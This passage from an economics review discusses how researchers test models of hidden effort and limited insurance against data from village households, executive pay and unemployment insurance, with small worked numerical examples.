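| Consumption and income | Hidden effort, sometimes tied with freedom to leave or saving only | Hidden effort or full insurance |
| Investment and income | Saving only, or saving and borrowing | Saving only |
| All of these together | Saving only, or saving and borrowing | Hidden effort |

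Rural households' business assets changed little from year to year, and their investment depended on their cash. Both facts favour the models with few financial links. But the households' consumption was smoother than those models suggest, and Karaivanov and Townsend found some evidence that family networks helped smooth it.

They also checked whether their method could identify the correct model in artificial data, which they generated from the hidden-effort model with a large amount of measurement error. Using data on investment, assets and income, they could rule out only the model with no financial links. Adding consumption data helped considerably. When they applied a test like Ligon's to the real data, it favoured saving and borrowing in some samples and hidden effort in others.

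Their results contradict Kinnan's less than they first appear to, because the best of the six models can still be wrong and none of the six includes hidden income. Kinnan makes a similar point about earlier studies, most of which compared a model with one obstacle to insurance against models of full insurance and no insurance. A model of hidden effort can fit best in such a comparison even if the real obstacle is something else.

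The Indian villages show how easily this can happen. Besides Ligon's result, Kinnan describes a study by Lim and Townsend (1998) in which a model with hidden effort fitted the data better than models of saving or full insurance. But Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) found that, in the same villages, a model in which households were free to leave the insurance arrangement explained how consumption changed over time, though not why households with high incomes consumed so little.

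Ligon and Schechter, in *Structural Experimentation to Distinguish Between Models of Risk Sharing with Frictions*, tried to separate explanations for limited risk sharing. They had villagers in rural Paraguay divide money in games, and varied what the players knew and could choose. In most villages, the choices were consistent with private information limiting insurance. The evidence is useful because the researchers controlled the information, but it doesn't separate hidden effort from hidden income, since both are private information.

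Differences in households' attitudes to risk also make the theory harder to test, because a cautious household may have steadier consumption without any contract. *Risk Pooling and Precautionary Saving in Village Economies* (Fafchamps and Shrinivas, 2022) estimates each household's attitude to risk and time before testing how well a village shares risk. Kinnan's 2011 test assumed that all households had the same preferences.

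*Digital Safety Nets* (Karaivanov, Mojon and colleagues, 2026) identifies the best-fitting model for groups such as Thai households and Spanish firms, then simulates how much each group would gain from digital insurance contracts designed around its particular obstacles. The first step compares theories with data. The simulated gains are large, but they are only as reliable as the model used to calculate them.

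### Executive pay

Researchers can observe executives' pay and their companies' results. Mukoyama and Şahin cite Gibbons and Murphy (1992), who found that pay responded less to performance for recently appointed chief executives than for those close to retirement. Gompers and Lerner (1999) found a similar difference between young and old venture capital organizations.

Mukoyama and Şahin see these findings as support for their model, in which effort has lasting effects. But in Rogerson's model, where effort has no lasting effects, the contract also ties pay less closely to results in the first year than in the second.

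Gibbons and Murphy's findings also fit an explanation based on reputation, which *Learning through a Smokescreen* (Cella, Ellul and Gupta) describes. A new chief executive has little track record, so early results strongly affect what shareholders think of her and what she will earn later. This gives her a reason to work even if her current pay hardly depends on those results. The reason fades as she nears retirement, and direct incentives have to replace it.

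Some studies instead estimate a complete model of the contract. *Promotion, Turnover and Compensation in the Executive Market* (2010) combines hidden effort with the prospect of promotion. It finds that pay responds more strongly to the company's performance at higher ranks. In its preliminary estimates, firms would pay almost nothing to remove the problem of hidden effort at the lower ranks. These estimates of the cost of hidden effort assume that the model is right, so they do not test whether hidden effort is the reason for the contract.

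Hu (2019) adds competing job offers to a dynamic model of hidden effort and estimates the model from the careers of executives at listed American firms. In the model, the hope of a better offer partly replaces bonuses, shares and options as an incentive. The model can account for why executives at larger firms have faster pay growth and get more of their incentives from performance pay. This is some evidence for the model, but a simpler model of talent and competition might match the same facts.

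Pay may also reflect the executive's power over the board. Edmans and Gabaix (2016), in *Executive Compensation*, observe that traditional theories of pay do not explain the data well, which seems to suggest that executives enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. They argue that newer theories, in which pay serves shareholders, may suit a chief executive's position better.

### Unemployment insurance

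A government that insures workers against unemployment cannot see how hard they look for work. Shavell and Weiss (1979) and Hopenhayn and Nicolini (1997) treated this as repeated moral hazard. According to Mukoyama and Şahin's summary, the optimal benefit in both studies falls steadily the longer a worker stays unemployed.

The inverse Euler equation shows why. Suppose a worker receives a benefit this month while looking for a job. Searching lowers her utility by 1 unit and raises her chance of finding a job from 1/4 to 3/4. Next month she either works, with pay that the government can tax or subsidise, or receives a second benefit. To make searching worthwhile, the job must give her 2 more units of utility than the second benefit. With the quadratic cost from the running example, the utility she gets from the first benefit must equal the average she gets from the job and the second benefit,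 weighted by their probabilities when she searches. The job must therefore give her 0.5 units more than the first benefit, and the second benefit must give her 1.5 units less than the first.

In money terms, if the first benefit is 3, the second is 0.56, while her after-tax pay in a job is 4.06. The benefit falls this steeply because the whole incentive has to come in one month. If finding a job also raised her income in later months, the benefit could fall more gently.

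Mukoyama and Şahin change one assumption, so that looking for work this month also improves the chance of finding a job later. The best benefit can then stay constant for two periods and drop sharply in the third. This is closer to the American system, in which payments are constant until they stop.

All of these studies calculate what a government should do if the theory is correct. A system with constant benefits is not evidence against Hopenhayn and Nicolini, because legislators may have had other aims or chosen badly. For the same reason, the resemblance between the American system and Mukoyama and Şahin's schedule does little to confirm their model. To test either model, researchers would have to find out how search responds when benefits change, and whether early search has lasting effects.

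### Other reasons for pay to depend on the past

Past results can affect later pay simply because they reveal how able an employee is, so even clear evidence of such a link would not show that the employer is using Rogerson's contract. Suppose half of all salespeople are talented and land an order with probability 7/8 if they work, while the others do so with probability 5/8. A salesperson's expected chance of a second-year order is then 0.771 after a first-year order and 0.688 after none. If an order is worth 3 and employers compete for her, her second-year pay will be 0.25 higher after a first-year order, although nobody designed this difference to make her work.

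Job changes can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose the salesperson's firm closes for reasons unrelated to her work. If other firms can see her record, she would still receive a reward based on talent in her next job, but she would lose a reward that her old firm had deferred by contract. Pay after a bad year is also informative. Under full commitment, she may have to accept less than she could get elsewhere, whereas an employer who has only learned that she is less able cannot pay her less than rivals would offer.

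Deferred pay can also serve to discourage shirking rather than to spread rewards for past results. In Lazear's theory, pay rises over a career so that workers have something to lose if they shirk and are dismissed. Nieken and Schmitz compare their experiment with one by Huck, Seltzer and Wallace (2011), in which a worker's pay did not depend on output in the same period, but low effort could lead to dismissal. Workers responded strongly to deferred pay, though only a sizable minority of employers postponed all payment beyond the first period.

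A firm that defers pay only to discourage quitting has no reason to pay more after a good year than after a bad one. A researcher could therefore compare the pay of people with the same length of service but different past results. A difference would suggest learning or a contract with memory, and the evidence from job changes could then help distinguish the two.
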